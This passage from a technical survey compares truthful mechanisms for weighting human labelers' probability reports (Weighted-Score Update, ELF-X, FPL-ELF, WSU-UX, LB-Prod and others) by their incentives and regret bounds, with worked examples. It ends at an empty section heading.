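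Hao and Duan pool reports using relative weights but define each labeler's payoff as a sum of raw weights. In their 2024 paper, they remark that all weights fall over time and that only relative weights matter for pooling. They also note that the system could start every labeler at 1/N instead of 1 without changing any pooled report. But that change would divide each labeler's payoff by N. They kept this payoff in 2026. Their extension to any increasing function of a labeler's expected total weight doesn't cover shares, which also depend on the other labelers' weights.

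Which version fits depends partly on how the developer pays. If the developer paid a fixed rate per unit of weight, absolute weight would be the right measure. But the update rule can only lower weights, so everyone's pay would shrink from round to round even if the quality of their work didn't change. A developer with a fixed budget is more likely to divide it in proportion to weight, which means paying labelers by share.

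### A small lie that pays

Freeman and colleagues give a counterexample that uses the same update as Hao and Duan's, with squared error. Take three labelers with equal weights and a step size of 0.5. The first believes 0.5, and the other two report 0. If the first labeler reports $q$, their expected share in the next round is

$$0.5 \times \frac{1-0.5(1-q)^2}{2-0.5(1-q)^2} \;+\; 0.5 \times \frac{1-0.5q^2}{3-0.5q^2}$$

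The first fraction is the first labeler's share if the outcome is 1, and the second is their share if the outcome is 0. The other two labelers lose half their weight if the outcome is 1 and keep all of it if the outcome is 0. The total is therefore smaller when the outcome is 1, and each unit of the first labeler's weight is a larger share of it, so their best report leans toward 1. That report is about 0.53, and it raises their expected share from 0.3855 to 0.3857.

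With a smaller step size, the incentive almost disappears. For three labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives a step size of about 0.1. The best report is then 0.508, and the gain is less than two millionths.

Labelers have to guess what the others will report to know whether to report above or below their true belief. The direction also depends on how much influence they already have. Suppose the first labeler holds 80% of the influence, still believes the probability of outcome 1 is 0.5, and faces others who all report 0. With a step size of 0.5, the best report is now about 0.42. If the outcome is 1, this labeler's share will be close to its ceiling anyway, so they gain more by protecting their share against an outcome of 0, when the others do well.

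Hao and Duan's theorem is correct for the payoff they define. But both papers say that labelers want influence over the pooled report, and the rule is not exactly truthful for labelers with that aim. In this example, the violation has little practical effect, because a report that is off by 0.03 adds only 0.001 to the expected squared error. It matters more for the 2026 paper's claim to novelty. That paper cites Freeman and colleagues but says that existing schemes for strategic labelers rely on payments, cover only one-shot or offline decisions, or lack a guarantee of vanishing regret in repeated settings with checked outcomes. Freeman and colleagues' rule has none of these limitations if labelers look only one round ahead.

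### Weighted-Score Update

That rule, Weighted-Score Update, comes from the theory of wagering mechanisms. In the version Nicolas Lambert and colleagues described in 2008, each participant states a probability and stakes some money on it. Once the outcome is known, the mechanism redistributes the stakes. Participants with below-average error make money, the others lose money, and the mechanism pays out exactly what it took in.

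Freeman and colleagues treat influence shares as the money. In every round, each labeler stakes a fraction $\eta$ of their share and keeps the rest. With $s_i^t$ for the share of labeler $i$ in round $t$ and $L_i^t$ for their squared error, the new share is

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t\big(1 - \eta\,(L_i^t - \bar L^t)\big), \qquad \bar L^t = \sum_j s_j^t L_j^t$$

The update changes the simple rule only by subtracting the share-weighted average error from each labeler's own error. A labeler with a below-average error now gains share directly, and the system never has to rescale the weights.

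The fraction $\eta$ is the step size. If labelers staked their whole share, they could lose most of it in one bad round. Suppose one of ten equal labelers is certain and wrong while the other nine are certain and right. That labeler's share would fall from 10% to 1% if everyone staked everything, but only to 9.1% with a step size of 0.1.

Take labelers A, B and C from the earlier example, with reports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and an outcome of 1. They start with equal shares, so the average error is 0.27. With a step size of 0.2, the round goes as follows:

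| Labeler | Squared error | Error minus average | New share | New share under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −0.26 | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| B | 0.16 | −0.11 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| C | 0.64 | 0.37 | 30.9% | 30.7% |

The shares always add up to one. The total changes by $-\eta$ times the sum of $s_i^t(L_i^t - \bar L^t)$, and that sum is zero because $\bar L^t$ is the weighted average of the errors.

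To see why honesty is best, note that a labeler's own error appears twice in the formula, once directly and once inside the average. Collecting the two terms gives

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t\Big[\,1 - \eta\,(1-s_i^t)\,L_i^t + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} s_j^t L_j^t\Big]$$

The other labelers' errors form a separate term, which labeler $i$ cannot affect. Whatever the others report, labeler $i$ gets the largest expected share by making their own expected squared error as small as possible, and the honest report does that. Under the simple rule, the other labelers' errors are in the denominator, where they change how much each bit of accuracy is worth. Here are both rules in Freeman and colleagues' example:

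| Rule and report of the first labeler | Share if the outcome is 1 | Share if it is 0 | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, honest report of 0.5 | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% |
| Simple rule, report of 0.533 | 47.12% | 30.02% | 38.57% |
| Weighted-Score Update, honest report of 0.5 | 41.67% | 30.56% | 36.11% |
| Weighted-Score Update, report of 0.533 | 42.02% | 30.18% | 36.10% |

Labelers who hold almost all or almost none of the influence have little incentive to report truthfully. A report that differs from labeler $i$'s belief by $d$ reduces their expected share by $\eta s_i(1-s_i)d^2$, which is close to zero when their current share $s_i$ is near 0 or 1.

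The regret proof is shorter than the one for the simple rule, since there is no total weight to track. The best labeler starts with a share of 1/N, and no share can exceed 1. Each round multiplies that labeler's share by $1 - \eta(L_*^t - \bar L^t)$, where $L_*^t$ is the best labeler's error. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$ again gives

$$R(T) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta T = 2\sqrt{T \ln N} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}$$

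For five labelers and 100 rounds, the bound is 25.4, slightly better than the 26.9 that Hao and Duan prove. It holds whether the system picks one labeler's report at random according to the shares or averages the reports. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) point out in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that this matches the best possible rate for honest labelers. This is true for losses in general, but Hedge does much better with squared error. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a truthful rule could match Hedge in that case.

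### Labelers who look further ahead

Weighted-Score Update makes honest reporting optimal for a myopic labeler, who cares only about their share in the next round. Freeman and colleagues show that this guarantee fails for forward-looking labelers. In their example, two labelers start with equal shares. The first labeler's beliefs are 0.7 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2, and the second labeler reports 0.4 and then 0. Honest reporting in round 1 does not quite maximize the first labeler's expected share after both rounds.

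A labeler's gain in a round is $\eta s(1-s)$ times their advantage in accuracy, where $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is their share at the start of the round. The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest when the share is one half. The first labeler expects to be more accurate in round 2, with an expected error of 0.24 against 0.60, and will gain most if their share is still near one half. Large swings in their share in round 1, up or down, reduce that gain. With a step size of 0.5, the first labeler therefore does best to hedge slightly in round 1 and report 0.694, which gains them about 0.000004 over reporting 0.7. A labeler who expected to be less accurate in round 2 would want larger swings, and would exaggerate in round 1.

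The simple rule avoids this problem if labelers care about absolute weight, because its multipliers don't depend on how much weight a labeler already has. The multiplier on a labeler's share does have to depend on its current size, because a share can't grow past 100%.

Freeman and colleagues didn't determine whether the incentive can ever be much larger than in their example.

### Event lotteries

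Forecasting competitions have a more extreme version of the same problem, because only the top forecaster gets the prize. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* gives an example with a single event that has a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the most accurate but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. By reporting 0 or 1, she would raise her chance of winning from zero to one half. The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting competition on the data science site Kaggle admitted to skewing their predictions.

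In 2018 Witkowski and colleagues proposed replacing the total score with a series of lotteries. Each event has one point as its prize, and more accurate forecasters have a better chance of winning it. The forecaster with the most points wins the competition. Freeman and colleagues adapted this idea to repeated pooling and called the result ELF-X. Before each new round, the system holds a lottery for every past round, in which labeler $i$ wins the point with probability

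$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 - L_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j L_j\right)$$

The system then follows whoever has the most points, breaking ties at random. Before the next round, it discards the results and reruns all the lotteries. A labeler's influence share is the probability of finishing with the most points. In the round above, A, B and C have chances of 42%, 37% and 21% of winning the point.

Under ELF-X, honest reporting is best even for forward-looking labelers. A labeler's report affects only that round's lottery, and reporting honestly maximizes their expected chance of winning the point and minimizes every rival's. Whatever the results of the other lotteries, winning the point can only help the labeler, and a rival winning it can only hurt them. The labeler therefore doesn't need to consider later rounds.

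The average in the formula has to include labeler $i$'s own error. Witkowski and colleagues' original formula leaves it out. When two labelers report only 0 or 1, the one who is right then gets the point for certain, and the system always follows the current leader. If the two take turns being right, they are tied before every odd round, and the system picks one at random. In every even round it follows the leader, who is about to be wrong. The system is therefore wrong in three quarters of the rounds on average, while each labeler is wrong in half.

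Freeman and colleagues could not prove that the regret of ELF-X per round goes to zero.

### Exact truthfulness with vanishing regret

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem with a modified lottery. Their mechanism, FPL-ELF, was the first to combine vanishing regret with exact truthfulness for forward-looking labelers. It chooses whom to follow in each round as follows:

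1. For every past round, draw one labeler at random as the candidate, with equal chances for all.
2. Give the candidate a penalty point with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}L$, where $L$ is their error in that round. Nobody else can get a point for that round.
3. Add up the points and follow the labeler with the fewest, using a small random number to break ties.

As in ELF-X, the system redraws all the points before each round. A labeler earns a dollar each time the mechanism selects them, but may value some rounds more than others, for example by caring only about the last. In every such case, honest reporting is strictly better than any other strategy.

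The regret proof relies on the points being a noisy measure of each labeler's total error. Multiplying a labeler's points in a round by 4N and subtracting 2 gives a number whose expected value is their error in that round. FPL-ELF therefore belongs to a well-studied family of algorithms called follow the perturbed leader, which add random noise to each labeler's total loss and follow the labeler with the lowest result. These algorithms have low regret if the leader rarely changes. Komiyama and colleagues found that penalty points work better than prizes for this reason. With penalties, the leader can lose the lead only after being drawn as the candidate, which happens once in N rounds on average, whereas with prizes any other labeler could overtake by winning a point.

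If T is at least N, the expected regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{TN}\,\log T$$

Average regret per round goes to zero, but more slowly than under Weighted-Score Update, whose regret grows with $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Komiyama and colleagues think the $\log T$ factor comes from their proof technique rather than from the mechanism. The dependence on N increases regret more, since with 50 labelers $\sqrt{N}$ is 7.1 and $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is 2.0.

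The $\sqrt{N}$ factor arises because each lottery uses only one labeler's error. Letting every labeler draw a penalty point independently in every round would remove this factor if the labelers were honest, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that it would make the mechanism untruthful. The same outcome would then determine several labelers' points, so each labeler would again have a reason to consider how the others will do if the outcome is 1 and if it is 0. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful mechanism of this kind can avoid the $\sqrt{N}$ factor.

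To compare the rules, suppose A, B and C have the same errors as above in each of 50 rounds. The first two rules use a step size of 0.2, and the shares for the lotteries are approximate.

| Rule | Honesty maximizes a labeler's share in | A's share after 50 rounds | Proven growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | No round, in general | 82% | $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, if reports are honest |
| Weighted-Score Update | The next round | 82% | $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ |
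| ELF-X | All later rounds | 65% | None |
| FPL-ELF | All later rounds | 47% | $\sqrt{TN}\,\log T$ |

Under FPL-ELF, A's share would reach only about 67% after 500 rounds. A developer who used FPL-ELF to remove an incentive of a few millionths of a share would lose far more accuracy from slow learning than they would gain from removing the incentive.

### What labelers must believe about one another

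The truthfulness of FPL-ELF depends on an assumption called belief independence. Each labeler must believe that the outcome and the other labelers' reports in one round give no information about those in any other round. Within a single round, labelers may believe that the outcome and the others' reports are related.

Komiyama and colleagues show with an example why the assumption is necessary. Suppose a labeler has one rival and believes that the rival will do badly in every round if they do badly in the first, and will do well in every round otherwise. The labeler can compete only if the rival starts badly, so they should choose the first-round report that works best in that case. If the rival reports 0, they do badly when the outcome is 1, so the labeler should report a number close to 1 even if they believe the probability of that outcome is 0.5.

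This is a strong assumption for a panel of labelers, because new labelers don't know how skilled the others are and would learn about it from the early rounds.

The analysis also assumes that all outcomes and beliefs are fixed before the process starts, which fails in RLHF if reports affect later questions. But FPL-ELF works with more than two possible outcomes, so it could handle comparisons that allow ties.

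### Approximate truthfulness

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) instead limits how far a sensible report can be from honest. It calls a mechanism $\gamma$-approximately truthful if any report further than $\gamma$ from the labeler's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report is better whatever the other labelers do. This is stronger than the usual property, which requires only that lying gains little. A developer could achieve the usual property by choosing labelers mostly at random, but labelers would then have almost nothing at stake and might report anything.

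For Hedge, which the paper calls Multiplicative Weights, $\gamma$ is four times the step size, as long as the step size is below 1/4. When the step size is small, one report barely changes the denominator of a labeler's influence share, and the numerator is nearly linear in the squared error, so the incentive is close to that of a proper scoring rule. This holds for forward-looking labelers, however much they value each later round. The paper assumes that they regard the events as independent and don't revise their beliefs in response to other labelers' reports.

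A report that is off by at most $\gamma$ changes the squared error by at most $2\gamma$, or eight times the step size. If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the total extra error over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The system's regret, measured against the best labeler's true beliefs, therefore also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and it depends on the number of labelers $N$ only through $\ln N$. Giving up exact truthfulness avoids the factor $\sqrt{N}$.

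The guarantee is weak over short horizons. With a step size of 0.12, which suits five labelers and 100 rounds, it allows reports to differ from beliefs by up to 0.48. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 would require a step size of 0.0125, which suits about 10,000 rounds. But the actual distortion is likely to be much smaller than the bound. In the example with three labelers and two reports of 0, Hedge with a step size of 0.1 makes 0.508 the best report for a myopic labeler who believes 0.5, while the theorem would allow up to 0.9.

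Hedge's advantage over the original event lotteries, which are exactly truthful, also depends on the number of forecasters. The paper gives the number of events each method needs to select a forecaster whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. For a 95% chance of success with 100 forecasters, its formulas require about 166,000 events for Hedge and 444,000 for the lotteries. With ten forecasters, they require 120,000 for Hedge and only 30,000 for the lotteries. These figures are upper bounds, so both methods may need far fewer events.

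### A test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing exact truthfulness, using data from a public contest that FiveThirtyEight ran on forecasting National Football League games. Before each game, participants gave the probability that a particular team would win, and a leaderboard ranked the most accurate. The data cover two seasons of 267 games each. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 of 15,702 participants made a forecast for every game, and 375 of 15,140 did so the next season.

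From these complete records, the researchers drew ten random groups for each panel size and ran each algorithm 50 times per group. They compared the simple multiplicative rule, Weighted-Score Update, ELF-X and Hedge by their regret in squared error relative to the group's best forecaster. One version of each algorithm followed a single forecaster chosen at random according to the shares, and the other averaged the forecasts. They also tested algorithms that receive only one report per round.

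Weighted-Score Update performed almost identically to the simple rule in both versions, so making the rule truthful for shares barely affected performance. Its averaging version did considerably better than the theorem guarantees. Hedge did better than both rules, as its better bound for squared error would suggest. ELF-X's regret per round seemed to be falling, most clearly with five forecasters, but ELF-X did worse than Weighted-Score Update, especially on larger panels. Results for the second season were similar. Freeman and colleagues concluded that Weighted-Score Update is the better choice in practice even if labelers look ahead, because the incentives to lie were so small in the examples the researchers studied.

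All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the experiment measured only how accurately each one pooled them. The forecasters were not competing for influence under any of these rules. Their forecasts may not have been honest, since a public leaderboard gives people at the top a reason to gamble, like Alice in the example above.

Freeman and colleagues also simulated 50 labelers over 2,500 rounds. The probability of an outcome of 1 was 0.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. Some labelers tended to report low probabilities, some high ones, and some anything between 0 and 1, so the most accurate group changed halfway through. For a short time after the change, the lottery method did better than the others. The researchers suggest this was because it had shifted influence more slowly to the labelers who were accurate in the first half.

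Every averaging version had negative regret in this simulation. Low and high reports roughly cancel out, so a plain average of all 50 labelers is always close to 0.5 and has an expected squared error of about 0.25. A typical labeler in the low or high group has an error of about 0.31 over the whole run. The averaging version of ELF-X did best, and Freeman and colleagues could not explain why. It possibly did best because it concentrates influence slowly, which helps when the panel as a whole is more accurate than any of its members.

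## Querying one labeler at a time

Every rule so far grades the whole panel after each outcome. A system that can query only one labeler per round can grade only that labeler. It also can't average across labelers, which cut the squared error from 0.27 to 0.188 in the earlier example with three labelers. Hedge's very low regret for squared error depends on averaging, so a one-query system can't get it.

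### Exploration and exploitation

A simple policy would be to query every labeler once and then keep querying whoever has the lowest average squared error. Suppose A always believes and reports 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, for an expected error of 0.09, while B knows nothing and always reports 0.5, for an error of 0.25. A's first answer is wrong 10% of the time, which gives A an error of 0.81. The system then queries B in every later round, so A cannot improve its record. A wrong answer on A's second or third query has the same effect, so the system has a 27% chance of dropping A within three queries. After it drops A, regret grows by 0.16 per round. Averaged over all cases, regret eventually grows by at least 0.04 per round, so it is linear in the number of rounds.

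The system therefore sometimes has to query labelers who look worse, in case the record is misleading. This is called exploration, and querying the labeler who looks best is called exploitation. Balancing the two is known as the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines.

Exploration alone doesn't make the records comparable, because the system queries some labelers more often than others. Suppose it queries A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and their errors are 0.1 and 0.4. If it simply added up the errors it saw, each labeler's total would grow by 0.08 per round on average, and B would look as accurate as A. The standard correction is importance weighting, which divides an observed error by the probability of observing it and counts everyone else's error as zero:

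| | Probability | Estimated error of A | Estimated error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system queries A | 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 0 |
| The system queries B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far too large. If the system queried B only 1% of the time, an error of 0.4 would count as 0.4 / 0.01 = 40. With a step size of 0.1, the simple multiplicative rule would then multiply B's weight by 1 − 0.1 × 40 = −3, making it negative and therefore invalid. Hedge would multiply it by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, which is a large cut but leaves the weight positive. Hedge's exponential update can therefore handle very large estimates, but it rewards labelers for exaggerating. The linear update encourages truthful reports but needs the estimates to stay small so that the weights remain valid.

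### EXP3 and exaggeration

EXP3, the standard method for this problem, applies Hedge to importance-weighted errors. If labelers are honest, its regret grows as $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$. This is a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ larger than with a full panel, because the learner sees one report per round instead of N.

Hao and Duan prove that EXP3 isn't truthful, using an example with two rounds and one pair per round. In the first round, every labeler has a query probability of 1/N, so the system multiplies the observed error by N. For the labeler it queries, EXP3 works exactly like Hedge with a step size N times as large, so it also rewards exaggeration.

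In later rounds, the effective step size is the nominal step size divided by the labeler's query probability, so rarely queried labelers have the most to gain from exaggerating. Hao and Duan's settings for EXP3 give a step size of 0.021 with five labelers and 100 rounds. A labeler who believes 0.7 and has a 20% query probability does best to report 0.71. At a query probability of 1%, the best report would be 0.94, raising the labeler's expected weight by about 8%. But exploration limits this incentive, because the same settings reserve 21% of the queries for it and so keep every labeler's query probability at 4.3% or higher. At that minimum, the best report is 0.75 and the gain is about 0.1%.

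### Adding uniform exploration to a truthful rule

When the system queries one labeler per round, a natural assumption is that labelers want to be queried again. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that pays one forecaster $1,000 to research an event, while the others get nothing and never form a forecast. A forecaster wants a high probability of being selected next time, which depends on influence share rather than absolute weight.

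Freeman and colleagues adapted their Weighted-Score Update to this case. The new version, WSU-UX, adds uniform exploration. It keeps a share $s_i$ for each labeler, and each round has three steps:

1. Query one labeler at random. Labeler $i$'s query probability is $c_i = (1-\lambda)s_i + \lambda/N$, where $\lambda$ is the exploration rate.
2. Estimate that labeler's error as $L_i/c_i$ and everyone else's as zero.
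3. Apply Weighted-Score Update to the estimates.

Suppose A has a share of 0.9 and B has 0.1, with an exploration rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. B's query probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18. If the system queries B and finds an error of 0.36, B's estimated error is 0.36 / 0.18 = 2, and the average weighted by share is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. B's share falls to 0.1 × (1 − 0.05 × 1.8) = 0.091, and A's rises to 0.909.

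Honest reporting is best for a myopic labeler because their new share decreases linearly with their squared error, and their report doesn't affect the uniform part of the query probabilities. Exploration also keeps every query probability at or above $\lambda/N$, so no estimate exceeds $N/\lambda$, and the shares stay valid if the step size $\eta$ is at most $\lambda/2N$.

Exploration costs accuracy, as the regret bound shows:

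$$R(T) \le \lambda T + \frac{\eta N T}{\lambda} + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + 2\eta N T$$

The first term is the cost of querying at random, and the third is the cost of learning slowly. The second comes from noise in the best labeler's estimates, which is worst when the system rarely queries that labeler. More exploration lowers the second term but raises the first. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and $\eta$, regret is at most

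$$2\,(4T)^{2/3}(N \ln N)^{1/3}$$

At this rate, halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds, versus four times when regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$. For five labelers, the bound beats always answering 0.5 only after about 66,000 rounds. That is impractical if a round is a week of training, but more practical if the system can check each comparison before the next query, since a large project may collect over a million comparisons. The bound may also be pessimistic, because on the football forecasts WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3.

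### Why WSU-UX cannot do better

The second term in the bound arises because a linear update penalizes erratic errors more than steady ones with the same total, and importance weighting makes the estimates of a labeler's error erratic when the system rarely queries them. Suppose two labelers have an error of 0.5 in every round, and the step size is 0.02. The system grades the first in every round and multiplies their weight by 0.99 each time. It queries the second once every 20 rounds, each time estimating an error of 10 and multiplying their weight by 0.8. After 200 rounds, the first has a weight of 0.134 and the second 0.107, although they are equally accurate. Under the exponential update, both would have a weight of 0.135.

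A good labeler who starts badly can therefore take a long time to recover. Mortazavi and colleagues built such a case with two labelers to show that the T^(2/3) rate is a real limit of WSU-UX. For the first 1% of rounds, labeler 1 is always completely wrong and labeler 2 is always right. They swap for the remaining 99%, so labeler 1 is by far the better one overall. But during the first phase, labeler 1's share becomes so small that the system queries labeler 1 almost only when it explores, and each of those queries produces a very large estimated error.

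Mortazavi and colleagues prove that, unless the step size is very small or the exploration rate very high, regret over a long enough horizon is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta} + \frac{c_2\,\eta N T}{\lambda} + c_3\,\lambda T$$

for some positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. These terms match the main terms of the upper bound. Multiplying them together cancels both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ and leaves a constant times $NT^2$. The largest of the three must be at least the cube root of that product, which grows as T^(2/3), so no choice of settings can make all three small. The excluded settings do no better. A very small step size learns too slowly, and a very high exploration rate wastes too many queries.

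The proof did not settle whether a different truthful rule could reach $\sqrt{T}$. Mortazavi and colleagues noted that requiring truthfulness allows few other designs, which made WSU-UX a natural candidate.

### Correcting the estimate

In *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, also from 2024, Zimmert and Marinov reached the better rate by changing one line of WSU-UX. They reduce the estimate by a factor that depends on the labeler's query probability $c_i$:

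$$\text{estimated error} = \frac{L_i}{c_i}\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{c_i}\right)$$

The reduction is negligible for a labeler whom the system queries often and large for one whom it rarely queries. It compensates for the extra penalty from the linear update. For small $x$, Hedge's multiplier $e^{-x}$ is close to $1 - x + x^2/2$, and the linear update leaves out the $x^2/2$ term. Adding that term exactly would make the update depend on the square of the labeler's error, and the update would no longer be truthful. The reduction uses the error itself, so the update stays linear.

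This overcorrects. In the example with an error of 0.5, the estimate falls from 10 to 6, and the second labeler's weight after 200 rounds is 0.28 instead of 0.107, which puts it well above the 0.14 of the labeler graded every time. Overcorrecting adds little regret, because it only makes the system query neglected labelers somewhat more often. In the proof, the correction cancels the noise term for the best labeler, so the system no longer needs a high exploration rate. Regret then grows as $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$, as it does for EXP3 with honest labelers. The theorem sets the exploration rate at $\eta N/2$, which is too low for a lemma used in the proof. Raising the rate to $2\eta N$ meets the lemma's condition and doesn't change how fast regret grows.

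A second rule from the paper, LB-Prod, needs no importance weighting or uniform exploration. It subtracts the raw error from the queried labeler's score and then compensates all labelers in proportion to their shares:

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t\left(1 - \eta\,(\tilde L_i - k\, s_i^t)\right), \qquad k = \frac{s_q^t L_q}{\sum_j (s_j^t)^2}$$

Here $q$ is the labeler the system queried, and $\tilde L_i$ is labeler $i$'s error if $i = q$ and zero otherwise. A labeler with a large share is queried more often and so penalized more often, but also receives more compensation. On average, a labeler's share rises if their error is below a common benchmark and falls if it is above, which is what importance weighting was meant to achieve. In the first example, A has an error of 0.1 and a share of 0.8, while B has an error of 0.4 and a share of 0.2. The benchmark is 0.118, so on average A gains share and B loses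 it.

LB-Prod never divides by a query probability, so its estimates stay bounded. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{TN \ln T}$. For five labelers, its bound beats always answering 0.5 after about 6,000 rounds, less than a tenth of the number WSU-UX needs. The regret of TS-Prod, a third and more complicated rule, grows as $\sqrt{TN}$, or only with $\ln T$ if each labeler's errors come from a fixed distribution and one labeler is clearly the best.

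For myopic labelers, who care only about their query probability in the next round, these results show that seeing one report at a time does not make regret grow faster when reporting must be exactly truthful. Zimmert and Marinov leave forward-looking labelers to later work.

### Labelers who look ahead

Freeman and colleagues' example of a forward-looking labeler who gains by lying also works for WSU-UX, although the gain is again tiny. Komiyama and colleagues adapted their penalty lottery, FPL-ELF, to one report per round. The adapted rule is exactly truthful for forward-looking labelers and has vanishing regret, which no earlier rule had achieved for such labelers in this setting, even with approximate truthfulness.

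Their version randomly makes each round either an exploration round or an exploitation round. Honesty remains strictly best even for a labeler who finds out which past rounds were which. Expected regret grows no faster than

$$T^{2/3} N^{1/3} \log T$$

A rough calculation shows where the power of two thirds comes from. If the system explores in a fraction $\lambda$ of the rounds, those rounds add at most $\lambda T$ to the regret and give about $\lambda T/N$ graded reports per labeler. Estimates from that many reports are off by about $\sqrt{N/(\lambda T)}$, which adds at most about that much regret in each of the other rounds. The two sources of regret are equal when $\lambda$ is $(N/T)^{1/3}$, and each is then $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}$. With 50 labelers and 10,000 rounds, the system would explore in 17% of the rounds and grade each labeler about 34 times.

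EXP3 and the corrected version of WSU-UX avoid this drawback because they learn from every query, including those they make to get a good answer. Komiyama and colleagues believe that no truthful rule for forward-looking labelers can improve on T^(2/3), but they haven't proved it.

### The mixed selection rule

Hao and Duan returned to labelers who want a large absolute weight. Their mixed selection rule keeps two numbers for each labeler, an accuracy score $g_i$ and a weight $w_i$, which both start at 1. The system queries labelers with probabilities equal to their influence shares $s_i$. After the outcome comes in, it updates only the labeler it queried:

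$$g_i^{t+1} = g_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{L_i^t}{s_i^t}\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{s_i^t}\Big)\right), \qquad w_i^{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,g_i^{t+1} + \beta$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how much an error lowers the accuracy score. The second parameter, $\beta$, sets a floor under the weight, so that even a labeler with a terrible record still gets some queries. Hao and Duan call $\beta$ an exploitation parameter, but raising it makes the query probabilities more equal and so increases exploration. They recommend

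$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{7NT}}, \qquad \beta = 2\alpha N$$

With five labelers and 100 rounds, $\alpha$ is 0.021 and $\beta$ is 0.21. If a labeler has an error of 0.5 in the first round, their accuracy score drops to 0.952, their weight drops to 0.962, and their query probability falls from 20% to 19.4%. The floor keeps every query probability at or above $2\alpha$, so a single round never lowers an accuracy score by more than a quarter.

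The factor $1 - \alpha/s_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $s_i$ is the query probability, is the same correction that Zimmert and Marinov introduced, though Hao and Duan don't cite their paper. Zimmert and Marinov's rule then redistributes weight so that the total stays at one, while Hao and Duan's only lowers weights.

That difference affects both the incentives and the regret. A queried labeler's expected next weight is highest when they report honestly, because the update is linear in squared error. Hao and Duan extend this result to the sum of weights over all rounds. The extension isn't exact because later reductions depend on the labeler's share, which depends on earlier reports, and the floor makes that dependence nonlinear. The resulting incentive to misreport is probably too small to matter at the recommended settings.

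Absolute weight is also a strange goal for a labeler here, because it falls only when the system queries the labeler and finds an error. A labeler who values weight for its own sake would therefore prefer not to be queried. If a labeler instead wants more queries, their best report is close to their true belief but not exactly equal to it. With the settings above, a labeler whose belief is 0.7 would do best to report 0.697 in the first round.

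The larger problem is an error in Hao and Duan's proof of their claimed regret bound, $2\sqrt{7NT\ln N}$. Near the end, they bound $1/N$ from above by $2\beta/N$ on the grounds that $\beta$ is at most 1/2, but this step is valid only if $\beta$ is at least 1/2. Without it, the proof leaves a term that can grow in proportion to $T$.

The claim itself fails if even the best labeler keeps making errors, because every accuracy score then shrinks towards zero, leaving only the floor $\beta$ in each weight. Suppose the best of five labelers has an error of 0.1 in every round and the others have 0.2. With a horizon of 1,000,000 rounds, $\beta$ is 0.002, and the best labeler's accuracy score drops below $\beta$ after roughly 290,000 rounds. From then on, all five weights are close to $\beta$, and the system queries almost at random. In the last round, the best labeler's query probability is about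 37% with a horizon of 2,500 rounds, 23% with 100,000 and 20% with 1,000,000. Average regret per round therefore approaches 0.08, the same as for random querying, instead of zero. The problem doesn't show up in Hao and Duan's simulations because their best labeler is nearly perfect, with an average squared error of about 0.003.

A simple repair would be to divide each accuracy score by the sum of all the scores, then mix the result with uniform exploration, as WSU-UX does with its shares. The scores could then shrink together without affecting the query probabilities, and the rest of the proof appears to work with slightly different constants.

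The table compares these methods with the truthful rules for a full panel:

| Method | Reports seen per round | What labelers want | Growth of regret | Is honesty best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplicative rule | All | Absolute weight in all rounds | $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ | Yes |
| Weighted-Score Update | All | Share in the next round | $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ | Yes |
| FPL-ELF | All | Selection in any later round | $\sqrt{TN}\,\log T$ | Yes |
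| EXP3 | One | Absolute weight | $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$, if reports are honest | No |
| WSU-UX | One | Selection in the next round | $T^{2/3}(N \ln N)^{1/3}$ | Yes |
| WSU-UX with corrected estimates | One | Selection in the next round | $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$ | Yes |
| LB-Prod | One | Selection in the next round | $\sqrt{TN \ln T}$ | Yes |
| FPL-ELF with separate exploration | One | Selection in any later round | $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$ | Yes |
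| Mixed selection | One | Absolute weight in all rounds | $\sqrt{TN \ln N}$ claimed, but linear in the example above | Exactly for the next weight, approximately for later ones |

### Querying several labelers

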